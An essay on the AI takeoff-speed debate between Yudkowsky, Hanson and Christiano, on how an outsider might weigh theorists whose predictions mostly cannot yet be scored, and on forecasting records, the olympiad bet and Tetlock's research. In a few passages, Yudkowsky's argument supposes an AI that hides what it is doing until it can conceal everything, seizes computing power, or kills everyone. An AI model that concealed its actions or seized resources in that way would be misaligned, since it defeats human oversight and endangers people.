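# How far to trust AI takeoff theorists whose predictions mostly cannot be scored

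## The takeoff debate and the outsider's problem

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Since 2008 a small group of writers has disagreed about how long this period will last. In a fast takeoff it lasts hours to months, usually with one project pulling far ahead of the rest. In a slow takeoff it lasts years, and large economic effects are visible before the end. Even a slow takeoff may be very rapid by historical standards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definitions the research group AI Impacts reproduces, instead called a takeoff "slow" if it lasted decades or centuries and "moderate" if it lasted months or years.

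Takeoff speed matters because it determines what preparation can achieve. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the practical difference. In a slow takeoff, people see the change coming and can test systems somewhat below human ability. Governments have time to act, though no single actor controls the outcome. In a fast takeoff, people get little warning. They have to finish the technical safety work beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever builds the first system to take off has nearly all the control. Someone deciding where to donate or work would therefore put more into technical research if they expected a fast takeoff, and more into gaining influence over governments and companies if they expected a slow one.

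### Yudkowsky and Hanson, 2008 to 2013

The dispute began on Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson shared with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They debated in a long series of posts in November and December 2008 and again in person in 2011. MIRI published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in 2013.

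On 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that at some point in the development of AI he expected "a fast, local increase in capability", which he nicknamed FOOM. By "fast" he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". By "local" he meant that it would happen to one AI rather than to the world's AI industry. The resulting system could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades.

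His main reason was recursion. Human programmers cannot redesign their own brains, but an AI that finds a better algorithm for storing memories may be running the old one, and can then improve itself by swapping in the new one. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared this with a bond. If an investor spends the interest each year, the total interest collected grows linearly (y = mt), but if the investor buys more bonds with it, the total grows exponentially (dy/dt = my, which gives y = e^(mt)). Yudkowsky argued that when an AI feeds its improvements back into itself, the process should either peter out or explode. A takeoff at a pace comfortable for humans would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely.

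One reader objected that m can take any value in that equation, and no special value divides fast from slow. This is true of the equation, and with m at 0.03 a year it describes something like the present world economy. But Yudkowsky was relying on stronger feedback than the bond has, in which the growth rate itself rises as the system improves. Whether AI research has feedback that strong is an empirical question that the bond example cannot settle.

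Another of his reasons was that an AI might seize or rent a great deal of computing power at once. Hominid brains grew about fivefold in five million years, he noted, while a successful AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He also noted that humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees with 95% of the same DNA, which he called light evidence that general intelligence has a threshold.

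After listing these complications, Yudkowsky concluded that nobody could calculate the course of a takeoff, and that he would stick to qualitative predictions. A reader named Phil replied that someone who cannot predict quantities should not rule out a six-month takeoff. Yudkowsky answered that someone who cannot predict an asteroid's path can still estimate how small a keyhole it must pass through to hit the Earth. That is a fair reason to doubt that a takeoff will happen to run at the pace of human projects, but it does not support "weeks or hours" in particular.

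Hanson agreed that machines might one day speed up growth enormously. He thought past trends suggested that, sometime in the next century, the world growth rate would become a hundred to a thousand times higher over a transition of several years. But he did not accept that one project would pull far ahead of the rest. He distinguished a system's architecture, meaning its few most important design choices, from its content, the many small useful parts it accumulates. If AI improves mostly by gathering content, and developers share standards and content, then the whole industry may grow very quickly without any firm leaving the others behind. To pull ahead, one project would need a series of powerful architectural insights, each strong enough to bring the next within reach. Twenty insights that each double a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, and Hanson thought even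 that was nowhere near enough.

His historical example was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team demonstrated the mouse and working hypertext in 1968. Engelbart planned to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and he saw further ahead than almost anyone in his field. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Yudkowsky answered that better tools don't change the toolmaker's brain, whereas an AI can rewrite the part of itself that does the thinking.

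Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed less about duration than their slogans suggested. On 11 December Yudkowsky wrote that his core argument would work as well for a takeoff of two years as for one of a week. He reasoned that a two-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15 steps in a week, 10^17 in two years and 10^19 in a century, so the whole range looks narrow on a machine's timescale. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that projects have kept secrets for two years before. With Yudkowsky allowing up to two years and Hanson several, the length of a takeoff might not have distinguished their predictions, but its locality would have.

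### Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2018 to 2021

Hanson had expected AI to arrive first as emulations of human brains, but machine learning advanced sooner. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher (someone who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend), took over the case for gradual takeoff with his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He added a test, which the earlier debate had lacked. He predicted that world output will complete a doubling in some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and that an eight-year doubling will likewise come before a two-year one.

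World output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows a little under 3% a year. Doubling in eight years takes annual growth of about 9%, in four years about 19%, and in one year 100%. Christiano predicted that the economy would pass through the middle of this range instead of jumping over it, though according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano*, he still gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three.

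The test is looser than it sounds. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines AI that substitutes perfectly for human workers and whose output triples every year. If human output is 100, AI output runs 1.2, 3.7, 11, 33, 100 and 300 over six years. Total output goes from 200 to 400 in the last year, the first one-year doubling. It went from 101 to 200 in the four years before, and slight growth in human output would make that a full doubling too. Christiano's prediction would then come true even though AI went from under 4% of human output to three times human output in four years. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, also on Astral Codex Ten, makes the same complaint about the label "slow". In the researcher Tom Davidson's model of a "slow" takeoff, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and significantly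 superhuman systems follow within another year.

Christiano defended the prediction by arguing that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world. In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage, and the two men then had a conversation, published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Yudkowsky accepted that there are always precursors. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, it was an almost critical pile. But he denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology has anything like 95%, or even 10%, of the effect. The Go program AlphaGo added little to earlier AI techniques and still broke the trend in playing strength.

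Some of his objections concerned the world around the AI. Regulators can keep an imperfect product off the market for longer than it takes to build a dangerous one, so systems that are very powerful but not yet dangerous might never show up in output figures. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts. He expected world output to stay on trend until an AI killed everybody.

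Much of the argument was about whether the evolution of humans from chimp-like ancestors is a guide to AI. If evolution could turn a chimp-like animal into one that builds reactors with a modest number of genetic changes, perhaps AI can make a similar leap. Christiano replied that evolution was never selecting chimps for science or technology, so a large improvement could go unused for a long time, whereas AI companies select for usefulness and will pick up such improvements as they go. Yudkowsky replied that chimps can't build reactors because they are not general, and that the human case proves some designs gain many abilities at once. Christiano's point is a good reason not to rely heavily on the chimp comparison, though it leaves open whether companies can find, by steady effort, a design that nobody yet understands. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* came to a similar view of the comparison.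 It also complained that each man kept returning to the examples that suited him: nuclear bombs, Bitcoin and the Wright brothers for Yudkowsky, and chess engines, ships and the Industrial Revolution for Christiano.

The chimpanzees are weak evidence for either side, then, and the years since have not supplied anything much stronger.

### Why events have not decided the matter

World output has not yet doubled within four years, let alone one, so Christiano's test has no result yet. AI has improved in many steps, each building on the last, as a gradualist would expect, but Yudkowsky's view permits this too. In *Hard Takeoff* he placed "the real FOOM" at the point where an AI becomes smart enough to do AI theory. In 2021 he said that after any fast takeoff, people could look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed it.

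Smooth progress should still move an observer somewhat towards the gradualists, because the gradual view all but requires it, while the sudden view only allows it. How far to move depends on how many other histories the sudden view would have allowed, which Yudkowsky's qualitative predictions don't specify.

The sharpest disagreement is over what happens once AI does most AI research. Yudkowsky asks why the old growth curves should hold when the researchers speed up. To minds running a million times faster than ours, about 21 hours would feel as long as the time from Socrates to Turing, and he sees no reason they would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips. Christiano answers that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, so growth will already have sped up by the time the great one arrives.

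That stage has no clear starting point. AI systems already write code and generate training data for other AI systems, and people who follow the field disagree about how much of this counts as AI research.

Even once AI plainly does most of the research, Christiano's view will be easier to score than Yudkowsky's. If Christiano is right, the four-year doubling will be on record before the most dramatic changes arrive, but Yudkowsky mainly expects an outcome that nobody would survive to record.

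### Deferring, and keeping score

Someone who cannot wait for the result may have to defer. To defer is to adopt another person's view, or move towards it, because of who holds it rather than because one has checked the reasons. In *Deferring*, Cotton-Barratt (2022) contrasts this with holding an independent view, which is what a person believes before adjusting for what others believe. He argues that deferring is correct to the extent that one wants an accurate answer above all and will make the effort to find out whose judgement is better. Often these conditions hold only in part, and then it makes sense to defer partially, using other people's opinions to settle close calls but not clear ones.

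A theorist can deserve a good deal of deference about what to watch but very little about what to do. A reader might adopt a theorist's probability, such as Christiano's one in three for a fast takeoff. A reader might instead adopt a theorist's sense of what deserves attention, and start tracking how much AI research is done by AI because Yudkowsky expects the jump to come there, without sharing his confidence that it will come. This commits the reader to little, and Cotton-Barratt recommends it for people new to a subject. Deferring about a decision, such as whether to leave a job for technical safety research, asks the most of the adviser, because a good decision depends on the reader's own skills and circumstances, about which the adviser knows nothing. Cotton-Barratt warns in particular against reading an article and deferring to what one imagines its author would advise.

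Counting how many people hold a view is an unreliable way to judge it. Within a community, many people believe something because someone else does, and Cotton-Barratt points out that an observer then cannot tell how many of them reached the belief independently.

The natural way to judge a forecaster's probabilities would be to check their record of past forecasts. Such a record can show calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The Brier score measures accuracy more generally. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

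An invented forecaster gives three events probabilities of 90%, 60% and 20%, and only the first happens. The squared gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04. Their average is about 0.14, comfortably better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. If the first event had not happened either, its squared gap would have been 0.81 and the average about 0.40, much worse than 0.25. A score from three forecasts means little because a single outcome can change it this much. Checking calibration takes even more forecasts, since one or two events can't show whether things given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.

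Christiano gave fast takeoff a one in three chance. The squared error of that forecast will be 0.11 if takeoff is slow and 0.44 if it is fast. Yudkowsky's "AI go FOOM" can't be scored this way because it has no probability attached. Neither man has a long list of settled takeoff forecasts from which to calculate an average score. People have gone back over their old statements, but few of those included a date and a number, and the two men had great trouble finding something to bet on.

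Checking the arguments directly is hardly easier. It requires knowledge of machine learning, growth economics and some evolutionary biology, and people who know a lot about these subjects still disagree. In December 2008, after weeks of posts, Hanson wrote that he still did not understand Yudkowsky's argument from the brain sizes of chimps and humans. Yudkowsky described wearing himself out on a walk trying to work out why he held his view on how much of the AI problem comes down to a few large insights. Hanson also asked what Yudkowsky knew that other people did not, and why, if he had such revolutionary clues, he could not share them. An outsider has to ask both camps the same question, with less training than Hanson had to judge the answers.

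## Sorting a theorist's past statements

An outsider who can't yet judge the arguments can still look at what each theorist has predicted. Admirers remember the successful predictions and critics remember the failed ones, so it is safer to choose the texts in advance, for example everything a person wrote in one debate, or on one blog between two dates. The outsider then copies out every claim about the future and checks whether it is precise enough for both groups to agree on whether it came true, and whether they will find out before takeoff, while people can still act on the answer.

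Copied statements should keep the writer's own words. After months of argument, Yudkowsky named three developments he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training a single AI model, and world output doubling within a four-year period before the world ends. In the comments under his post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano replied that he never expected many such programmers, and did not expect a $10 trillion model until after the danger from misaligned AI had passed. Only the output doubling was a fair statement of his view. An outsider working from paraphrases will probably do worse than Yudkowsky did.

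The table places five claims according to the two questions.

| | Answer can arrive before takeoff | Answer arrives during takeoff or later |
|---|---|---|
| **Precise** | An AI will be able to win gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 (Christiano 8%, Yudkowsky 16%) | World output will double in four years before it doubles in one (Christiano, about two in three) |
| **Not precise** | Algorithms will matter more than computing power (Yudkowsky); AI developers will find it easy to share improvements (Hanson) | AI will undergo "a fast, local increase in capability" (Yudkowsky) |

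Christiano's output test shows that a precise prediction can still be scored too late to be much use. It has exact figures, and ordinary economic statistics would settle it. But in the worked example from *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, the four-year doubling ends only a year before the first one-year doubling does. Someone who waited for that result before choosing between technical research and government work would have about a year left to use it.

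Christiano and Yudkowsky ran into the same difficulty when they considered betting on the test. Christiano could win as soon as output had doubled in four years. Yudkowsky could win only once the end looked too close for four more years of growth, and Christiano suggested counting this as met if output grew 50% in one year after growing less than 10% the year before. He admitted that paying out right before the end, on rather arbitrary conditions, was unsatisfying. They also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make surprising predictions, but found no clean disagreement that would be settled in time.

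When a large claim cannot be scored, a theorist can sometimes derive a smaller claim from it that can be tested earlier. Christiano suggested one about training runs costing $1 billion, which he assumed he thought much more likely than Yudkowsky did. He did not think the result would refute anyone, because in his view events usually weaken a worldview modestly and seldom falsify it.

### Four requirements for a forecasting record

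Even a precise, early claim is only one data point. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), the pseudonymous forecaster Jotto999 argued that anyone who wants credit as a forecaster must register forecasts in advance, word them clearly enough that people agree on whether each event happened, attach probabilities to them, and make enough of them to rule out a fluke or cherry-picking. Jotto999 compared writers who skip these steps to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession without saying when, then takes credit whenever the market falls.

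An episode from the same spring shows how the requirements work. In April 2022 the users of Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, moved their median date for a weak form of general AI about five years earlier. Yudkowsky mocked them for moving slowly in a direction he had taken long before, and wondered whether a forecast of what they would predict in three years would be saner. A month later the date moved earlier by about as much again. In the comments under Jotto999's post, Yudkowsky claimed this as a successful advance prediction.

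One commenter replied that if the date had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. Another pointed out that Metaculus medians move a lot, and gave an 80% chance that the median on the general AI question would fall by another five years at some point in the next three years. That median was 2036 at one point in July 2022, 2043 in September, and later 2038. So even if Yudkowsky had written "this date will fall by five years within three years", he would have deserved little credit for being right. He may well have expected what he says he expected, but he never wrote it down in a form that could have been proved wrong.

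None of the four requirements concerns timing. Christiano could register a hundred unambiguous probabilities about the world economy during takeoff that meet all four requirements, and an outsider still could not score any of them today. The sorting procedure therefore also needs its question about timing.

### An audit of one fixed text

In 2023 a LessWrong user reviewed the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate in roughly the way described above. To avoid selecting especially good or bad predictions, the reviewer used only MIRI's book of the debate, which is more than 700 pages long. The reviewer kept only predictions on which strong evidence had since appeared, and preferred those that the book repeats in several places. Because these predictions had no probabilities attached, the reviewer asked for each one whether Hanson's or Yudkowsky's followers would have been more surprised by the following fifteen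 years.

Yudkowsky won two of the five clearest items. Hanson had praised Cyc, a project whose staff enter facts about the world by hand for a computer to reason with. Yudkowsky thought it close to worthless, and modern language models make no use of it. Hanson had also leaned slightly towards emulated brains arriving before hand-coded AI, while Yudkowsky expected AI first. AI now looks much nearer than emulated brains, but the reviewer gave this little weight because both men had allowed a wide range of dates.

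Hanson won the other three. Yudkowsky had argued that it would be hard for AI systems to exchange what they had learned, even if the same programmers built them to the same design, and equally hard for them to exchange improvements to their own programs. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they do in most technologies, and sharing to become easier. Developers have since largely settled on one design, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with speech, images and text alike. On the last item, computing power, Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter far more than better hardware, and guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. The reviewer answered that since 2012 nearly all progress had depended on enormous increases in computing power.

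All three of Hanson's items bear indirectly on takeoff. Easy sharing was one of his reasons for expecting the whole industry to advance together. And an AI that needs far more hardware must buy, steal or build it, which takes time and may attract attention.

The reviewer concluded that Hanson had done a little better, and that someone who gave Cyc a lot of weight might call it a draw. Commenters then disputed the verdicts, including the one on whether AI systems can exchange what they have learned. The reviewer had pointed out that developers reuse parts of trained networks for new tasks, and can merge two related networks by averaging their internal numbers. Christiano and another commenter gave this item to Yudkowsky instead. Christiano argued that developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything. Other commenters replied that averaging works for language models too, but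 agreed that the networks must share the early part of their training, which rules out most pairs of large models. Hanson and Yudkowsky had never said how much exchange would count.

The other item Christiano changed was one the reviewer had left undecided. Hanson thought AI would need the knowledge that humanity has accumulated, while Yudkowsky thought a good enough design could do without most of it. The program AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go without studying human games, which supported Yudkowsky's view. Language models supported Hanson's, because they learn from a large share of everything people have written. Christiano gave the item to Hanson because the most useful systems rely so heavily on imitating people.

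If each item is worth one point, Hanson leads 3–2 on the reviewer's clear verdicts, and Christiano's two changes make the score 3–3. Equal points are arbitrary, and the two items about sharing are nearly the same. But Hanson's lead is too small to decide whom to trust about takeoff, because it disappears when one informed reader changes two verdicts.

The computing item is stronger, even if, as one commenter argued, researchers in 2008 would have gained more from today's papers than from today's chips. Yudkowsky's guess was about a 2008 desktop computer, and the leading systems still need vastly more computing power than that.

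Christiano had discussed the same debate a year earlier, in the comments under Jotto999's post. He thought Yudkowsky's overall view in 2008 had been better than Hanson's, especially about how general AI methods would be. He also thought Yudkowsky looked bad on a central point, the chance that a small group could pull ahead of the world, because AI projects had become billion-dollar efforts. Another commenter objected that OpenAI had perhaps 60 people when it released GPT-3, and that teams of about ten would keep making leading advances. Ten months later somebody counted about 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list, and the objector accepted this as evidence against his view. Neither of them had set a threshold beforehand, but they could still agree on something because the number of contributors could be counted.

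A review of one fixed text can support a comparison between the people who wrote it. Hanson and Yudkowsky had the same length of time and the same topics, and the reviewer could not search twenty years of posts for one man's worst statement. The reviewer still chose which passages counted as predictions, and admitted to skimming parts of the book. The method can't measure calibration when the writers gave no probabilities. It also leaves out Christiano, who took no part in the debate. Only claims about the approach to takeoff have come due, so the review tests how well people predicted AI's development up to now, and they might have understood that well while being wrong about takeoff itself.

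### A list of one man's errors

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, used a different method in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He listed six examples of what he saw as Yudkowsky's overconfidence, and called them "cherry-picked" in the heading. He wanted to persuade people not to give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk more weight than those of other smart people who had thought about the subject for a long time.

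Two of the examples, which he considered fairly clear-cut, were dated predictions that turned out to be wrong. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and thought that people would almost certainly misuse it, probably causing human extinction. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

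Neither is about the speed of an AI takeoff. Both are very old, and Yudkowsky has disavowed everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel answered that the nanotechnology prediction closely resembles Yudkowsky's current one about AI, because in both a new technology is almost certain to bring doom soon. When critics compared the earlier prediction to a silly school essay, Garfinkel replied that very few people of that age found an organisation and spend years acting on such a belief. That is a good reason not to dismiss the example as trivial, but it doesn't show that the example is typical.

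Suppose two writers have each made a hundred predictions, and one was wrong six times and the other sixty. A critic could list six errors for either of them, and the two lists may look equally damning. Garfinkel's list supports the claim that Yudkowsky has made confident, dramatic predictions that failed. It doesn't show how often he has done so, or whether he has done so more often than the gradualists. Garfinkel wrote that a fuller survey would surely leave a better impression.

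A critic of Hanson could easily draw up a similar list. Hanson admired Cyc and predicted that AI would be able to use Cyc's hand-written facts well before ordinary human writing, but language models did the reverse. He called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. He also relied on a survey method that put human-level AI some 300 years away, which Christiano called crazy. The reviewer who read the whole book put Hanson slightly ahead in the debate, though someone who saw only this list would think he had lost badly.

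Another of Garfinkel's examples shows how a claim can change when somebody restates it. In the main text, Garfinkel writes that Yudkowsky, in the 2008 debate with Hanson, suggested economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude (a factor of 10^20) in little more than a week. A footnote shows that Hanson brought up the figure and that Yudkowsky answered that it "doesn't sound right" except for the final stage, after the AI has nanotechnology. Before that, he expected "some number of years" in which people push the AI up to a critical point. Garfinkel is right that the prediction stays extreme even at ten orders of magnitude, but anyone sorting claims about takeoff speed would also want to know about the years Yudkowsky expected beforehand.

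After a long discussion in the comments, Garfinkel posted a list of corrections he planned to make. He would either drop his conclusion about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky or argue for it properly, because he had done little to weigh Yudkowsky's errors against the reasons for listening to someone who had thought about the problem longer than anyone else. He would also explain that he had used the examples that came to mind first. He had meant them to be the main predictions behind each stage of Yudkowsky's career, but then realised he couldn't show that they were.

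He also narrowed his complaint about takeoff. He now said that nobody in the early or mid-2000s had good grounds for a very high credence in a fast takeoff, since its advocates had not yet answered several arguments for a slow one. This could be true even if a fast takeoff does happen. He still thought Yudkowsky was biased towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and he and the AI researcher Richard Ngo continued to disagree about how much credit to give for originality.

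### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano have settled one numerical disagreement about AI, which came out of their conversations in late 2021. They disagreed about how likely an AI was to be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. An AI built before the contest had to be able to win gold at at least one olympiad from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits and other conditions of the IMO Grand Challenge, a standing challenge to AI developers. Christiano gave this an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano later treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%, because Yudkowsky did not raise it when invited to.

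Two details of the wording could have caused trouble. The first was the Grand Challenge's requirement that developers publish their system's code before the contest. Yudkowsky objected to this early on, and said he would stand by his figure for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". The second was the deadline, because his figure was for the end of the year, while the written terms referred to an AI that existed before the July contest. Christiano discussed this mismatch on the page of a prediction market about the bet, and recalled that he too had once given a probability for the end of 2025, which was less than 4%. He had raised his figure after looking at real olympiad problems and the scores needed for medals.

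In July 2025 an OpenAI researcher announced that an experimental model had earned 35 of the 42 points, enough for gold, in posts that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. OpenAI had not released the model, and one commenter on Christiano's page at first doubted that the result met the standards of the bet. The prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was to resolve to yes if either party to the bet acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Another commenter later reported that it had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming". If so, Christiano accepted that the event had happened even though he had given it the lower probability, which is better evidence than a company's description of its own model.

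The size of the update depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the event was on one view than on the other. Here the ratio is 16% to 8%, or 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour. An observer who had thought the two men equally likely to have the better picture of AI should then raise Yudkowsky's probability from 50% to about 67%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 84% to 92%, and Yudkowsky's probability would have fallen only to 0.84/(0.84 + 0.92), or about 48%. Christiano expressed this in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. He said Yudkowsky would gain one bit if an AI won gold, and he himself would gain an eighth of a bit if none did. The asymmetry is fair because both men thought a gold unlikely.

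The result depends on the exact terms. With Christiano's early figure of 4%, the ratio would have been 4 to 1, and the even prior would have moved to 80%. This is a good reason to accept only the numbers both people settled on before the event.

Both men did worse than someone who had answered 50%, whose squared error would have been 0.25. Yudkowsky's was about 0.71 and Christiano's about 0.85. One bad score proves little, since events given 16% should happen about one time in six. Yudkowsky's forecast was not unusually bold. The Metaculus forecast was about 8% when they first discussed the question, but one commenter on Christiano's page gave 30%, and another thought that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%. Christiano said he would have preferred a bet in which Yudkowsky held the more unusual opinion.

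### Why the result says little about takeoff

An observer who applies the 2 to 1 ratio to takeoff must assume that whoever is better at predicting olympiad results is also better at predicting how takeoff will go. Christiano gave several reasons to doubt this before the result came in. He was testing an intuition about a field he had never worked in. Automated theorem proving had hardly any trend to extrapolate. It also had little corporate investment or economic importance, so it was a poor test of his claim that progress is smooth where many well-funded groups compete. He and Yudkowsky also seemed to favour similar methods for proving theorems.

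Christiano first suggested that someone who gave him and Yudkowsky equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight after a Yudkowsky win. A commenter thought this was far too strong because neither man had put much effort into the question, and proposed a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved his suggestion to a footnote. A factor of 1.05 raises an even prior to 51%, which makes almost no practical difference.

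But Christiano also wrote in advance that an olympiad gold might move him from a 30% chance of a "hard" (fast) takeoff to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on bursts of engineering effort than on the steady growth of machine learning systems. Going from 30% to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3, slightly more than the ratio in Yudkowsky's favor from the bet. Given Christiano's 8% chance of a gold, this update implies that four years without one should have lowered his figure only to about 28%.

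This seems to conflict with Christiano's remark, under Jotto999's post, that he expected the result of the bet to be "mostly noise". The two can be reconciled, because the remark was about whose judgement is better, while the move to 50% was about what the event implies about AI. Still, the reasons for doubt he listed also apply to that inference, and he introduced the 50% with "maybe". Someone who has adopted his one in three for a fast takeoff should at least know that he said in advance that a result like this might raise it to 50%, though other evidence since 2022 may have moved him back.

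### What a scored record would contain today

Christiano's clearest entry is the 8% he gave to an AI winning an olympiad gold. He also gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of the four olympiads, and set a rule for deciding which problem was hardest. The medal doesn't settle this second forecast, because an AI can score 35 out of 42 while failing one problem completely. Yudkowsky never gave a figure to compare with the 4%. Christiano also gave a probability for a fast takeoff, but that forecast has no outcome yet.

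Yudkowsky's record would include the 16%. As of 2022, a public registry of bets listed two that he had lost and none that he had won. One was at even odds. In the other he staked 1 against 20, so he only needed to think he had about a 5% chance of winning, and losing it shows very little. Bets like these put a limit on what a person believed but don't give an exact probability, so they can't go into a Brier score. His Metaculus profile had no resolved predictions then. One commenter mentioned that Yudkowsky had bought shares on 23 March 2020, the day the stock market reached its low for the year, but nobody had recorded this beforehand as a forecast with a probability.

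Yudkowsky also has an even-odds bet of $100, adjusted for inflation, with the economist Bryan Caplan on whether the world will be destroyed by 1 January 2030. The bet has a date and a result that nobody could dispute. But the odds are weak evidence of how likely he thinks that is, because neither man could use the money if the world ended.

Hanson's side of the debate book would add nothing to a scored record, because none of the predictions the reviewer assessed came with a probability. The two men who argued most about takeoff after him have one settled forecast in common, about a mathematics contest.

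## Using scored forecasts on other questions

Some forecasters have much longer scored records than the takeoff theorists. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting political experts' forecasts in the 1980s and scored thousands of them. Later, thousands of volunteers entered forecasting tournaments about current events, and researchers called the most accurate ones superforecasters. An outsider could adopt the views on AI of people who have scored well on other subjects, instead of the theorists' views.

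A forecaster's scores on other questions are only useful here if accuracy on those questions carries over to takeoff. Suppose, to invent an example, that a forecaster is two standard deviations better than average at predicting politics one year ahead, which puts her in roughly the top 2%. If the correlation between accuracy on those questions and accuracy on takeoff is 0.5, the best guess is that she is one standard deviation better than average on takeoff (2 × 0.5), or in the top 16%. If the correlation is only 0.1, the best guess puts her in the top 42%, and there is little reason to prefer her to anyone else. Nobody can measure this correlation, because no takeoff forecasts have come due. Researchers can only check whether accuracy carries over between other subjects, or from shorter-range forecasts to longer-range ones.

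Scores on other questions can help readers choose between a fast takeoff and a slow one only if accurate forecasters also hold a different mix of views on takeoff from inaccurate ones.

### Political forecasts from one year to twenty-five

Tetlock published his first large study in 2005, as the book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. In the usual procedure, which Collins describes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, an expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Tetlock then measured calibration and discrimination, which is how sharply a person separates outcomes that happen from those that don't.

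The experts barely beat a rule that gave every outcome one chance in three, although undergraduates did far worse. Rules that extrapolated from the recent past did better than the experts, and statistical models did better still. Experts were about as accurate outside their own field as inside it. The more accurate people tended to be "foxes", who combine many small and sometimes conflicting considerations, while the less accurate tended to be "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. When events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by 59% of the amount probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%.

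The poor scores of Tetlock's hedgehogs are some reason to discount the confidence of anyone who reasons mainly from one idea, in either camp. That includes Yudkowsky, if he is a hedgehog. But Tetlock's hedgehogs had many different big ideas, so an outsider can't tell from their poor scores which idea is wrong. The average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was also about as accurate as the average of the foxes'.

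The book contains some direct evidence that forecasting skill transfers to other kinds of questions. According to a summary of the book by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, people who did better on short-term forecasts also did better on long-term ones and on forecasts outside their field. But "long-term" here meant a few years, since most of the questions had ranges of one, three or five years.

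Forecasts over much longer ranges are difficult to study, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that many old ones are too imprecise to assess. But Tetlock had put some precise questions to small groups in 1988 and 1997, and the last of these questions came due in 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the answers. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely various countries were to declare that they had nuclear weapons, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated how likely various borders were to change.

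On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, which is not a significant difference. As the range lengthened, errors about borders also grew two and a half times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons. So expertise can help over 25 years, but here it helped only on nuclear weapons. Knowledge of AI might improve forecasts, as knowledge of nuclear programmes did, or it might not, as with borders.

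The study is small, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge its weaknesses. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, and they attribute the success partly to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The results may not carry over to a takeoff, which by definition is not a slow change in a placid period.

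The 1997 group also forecast whether anyone would use nuclear weapons in combat, a question more like takeoff. The specialists gave this a 5% chance within ten years and an 11% chance within 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. No one used them, so the specialists scored better. But for the next 50 years the two groups gave 29% and 30%, and for the next hundred 40% and 42%. The specialists' better score doesn't help with these longer forecasts, because both groups gave nearly the same answers.

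Tetlock and colleagues then worked out the scores for an imaginary history with a nuclear war before 2007. The specialists would have averaged 0.85 and the others 0.73, reversing the ranking. Whoever gives a rare event the lowest probability scores best in every year that it doesn't happen. For the same reason, someone who thinks a fast takeoff almost impossible will build a good record on that question until one occurs, even if the true chance is substantial.

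### The existential-risk tournament

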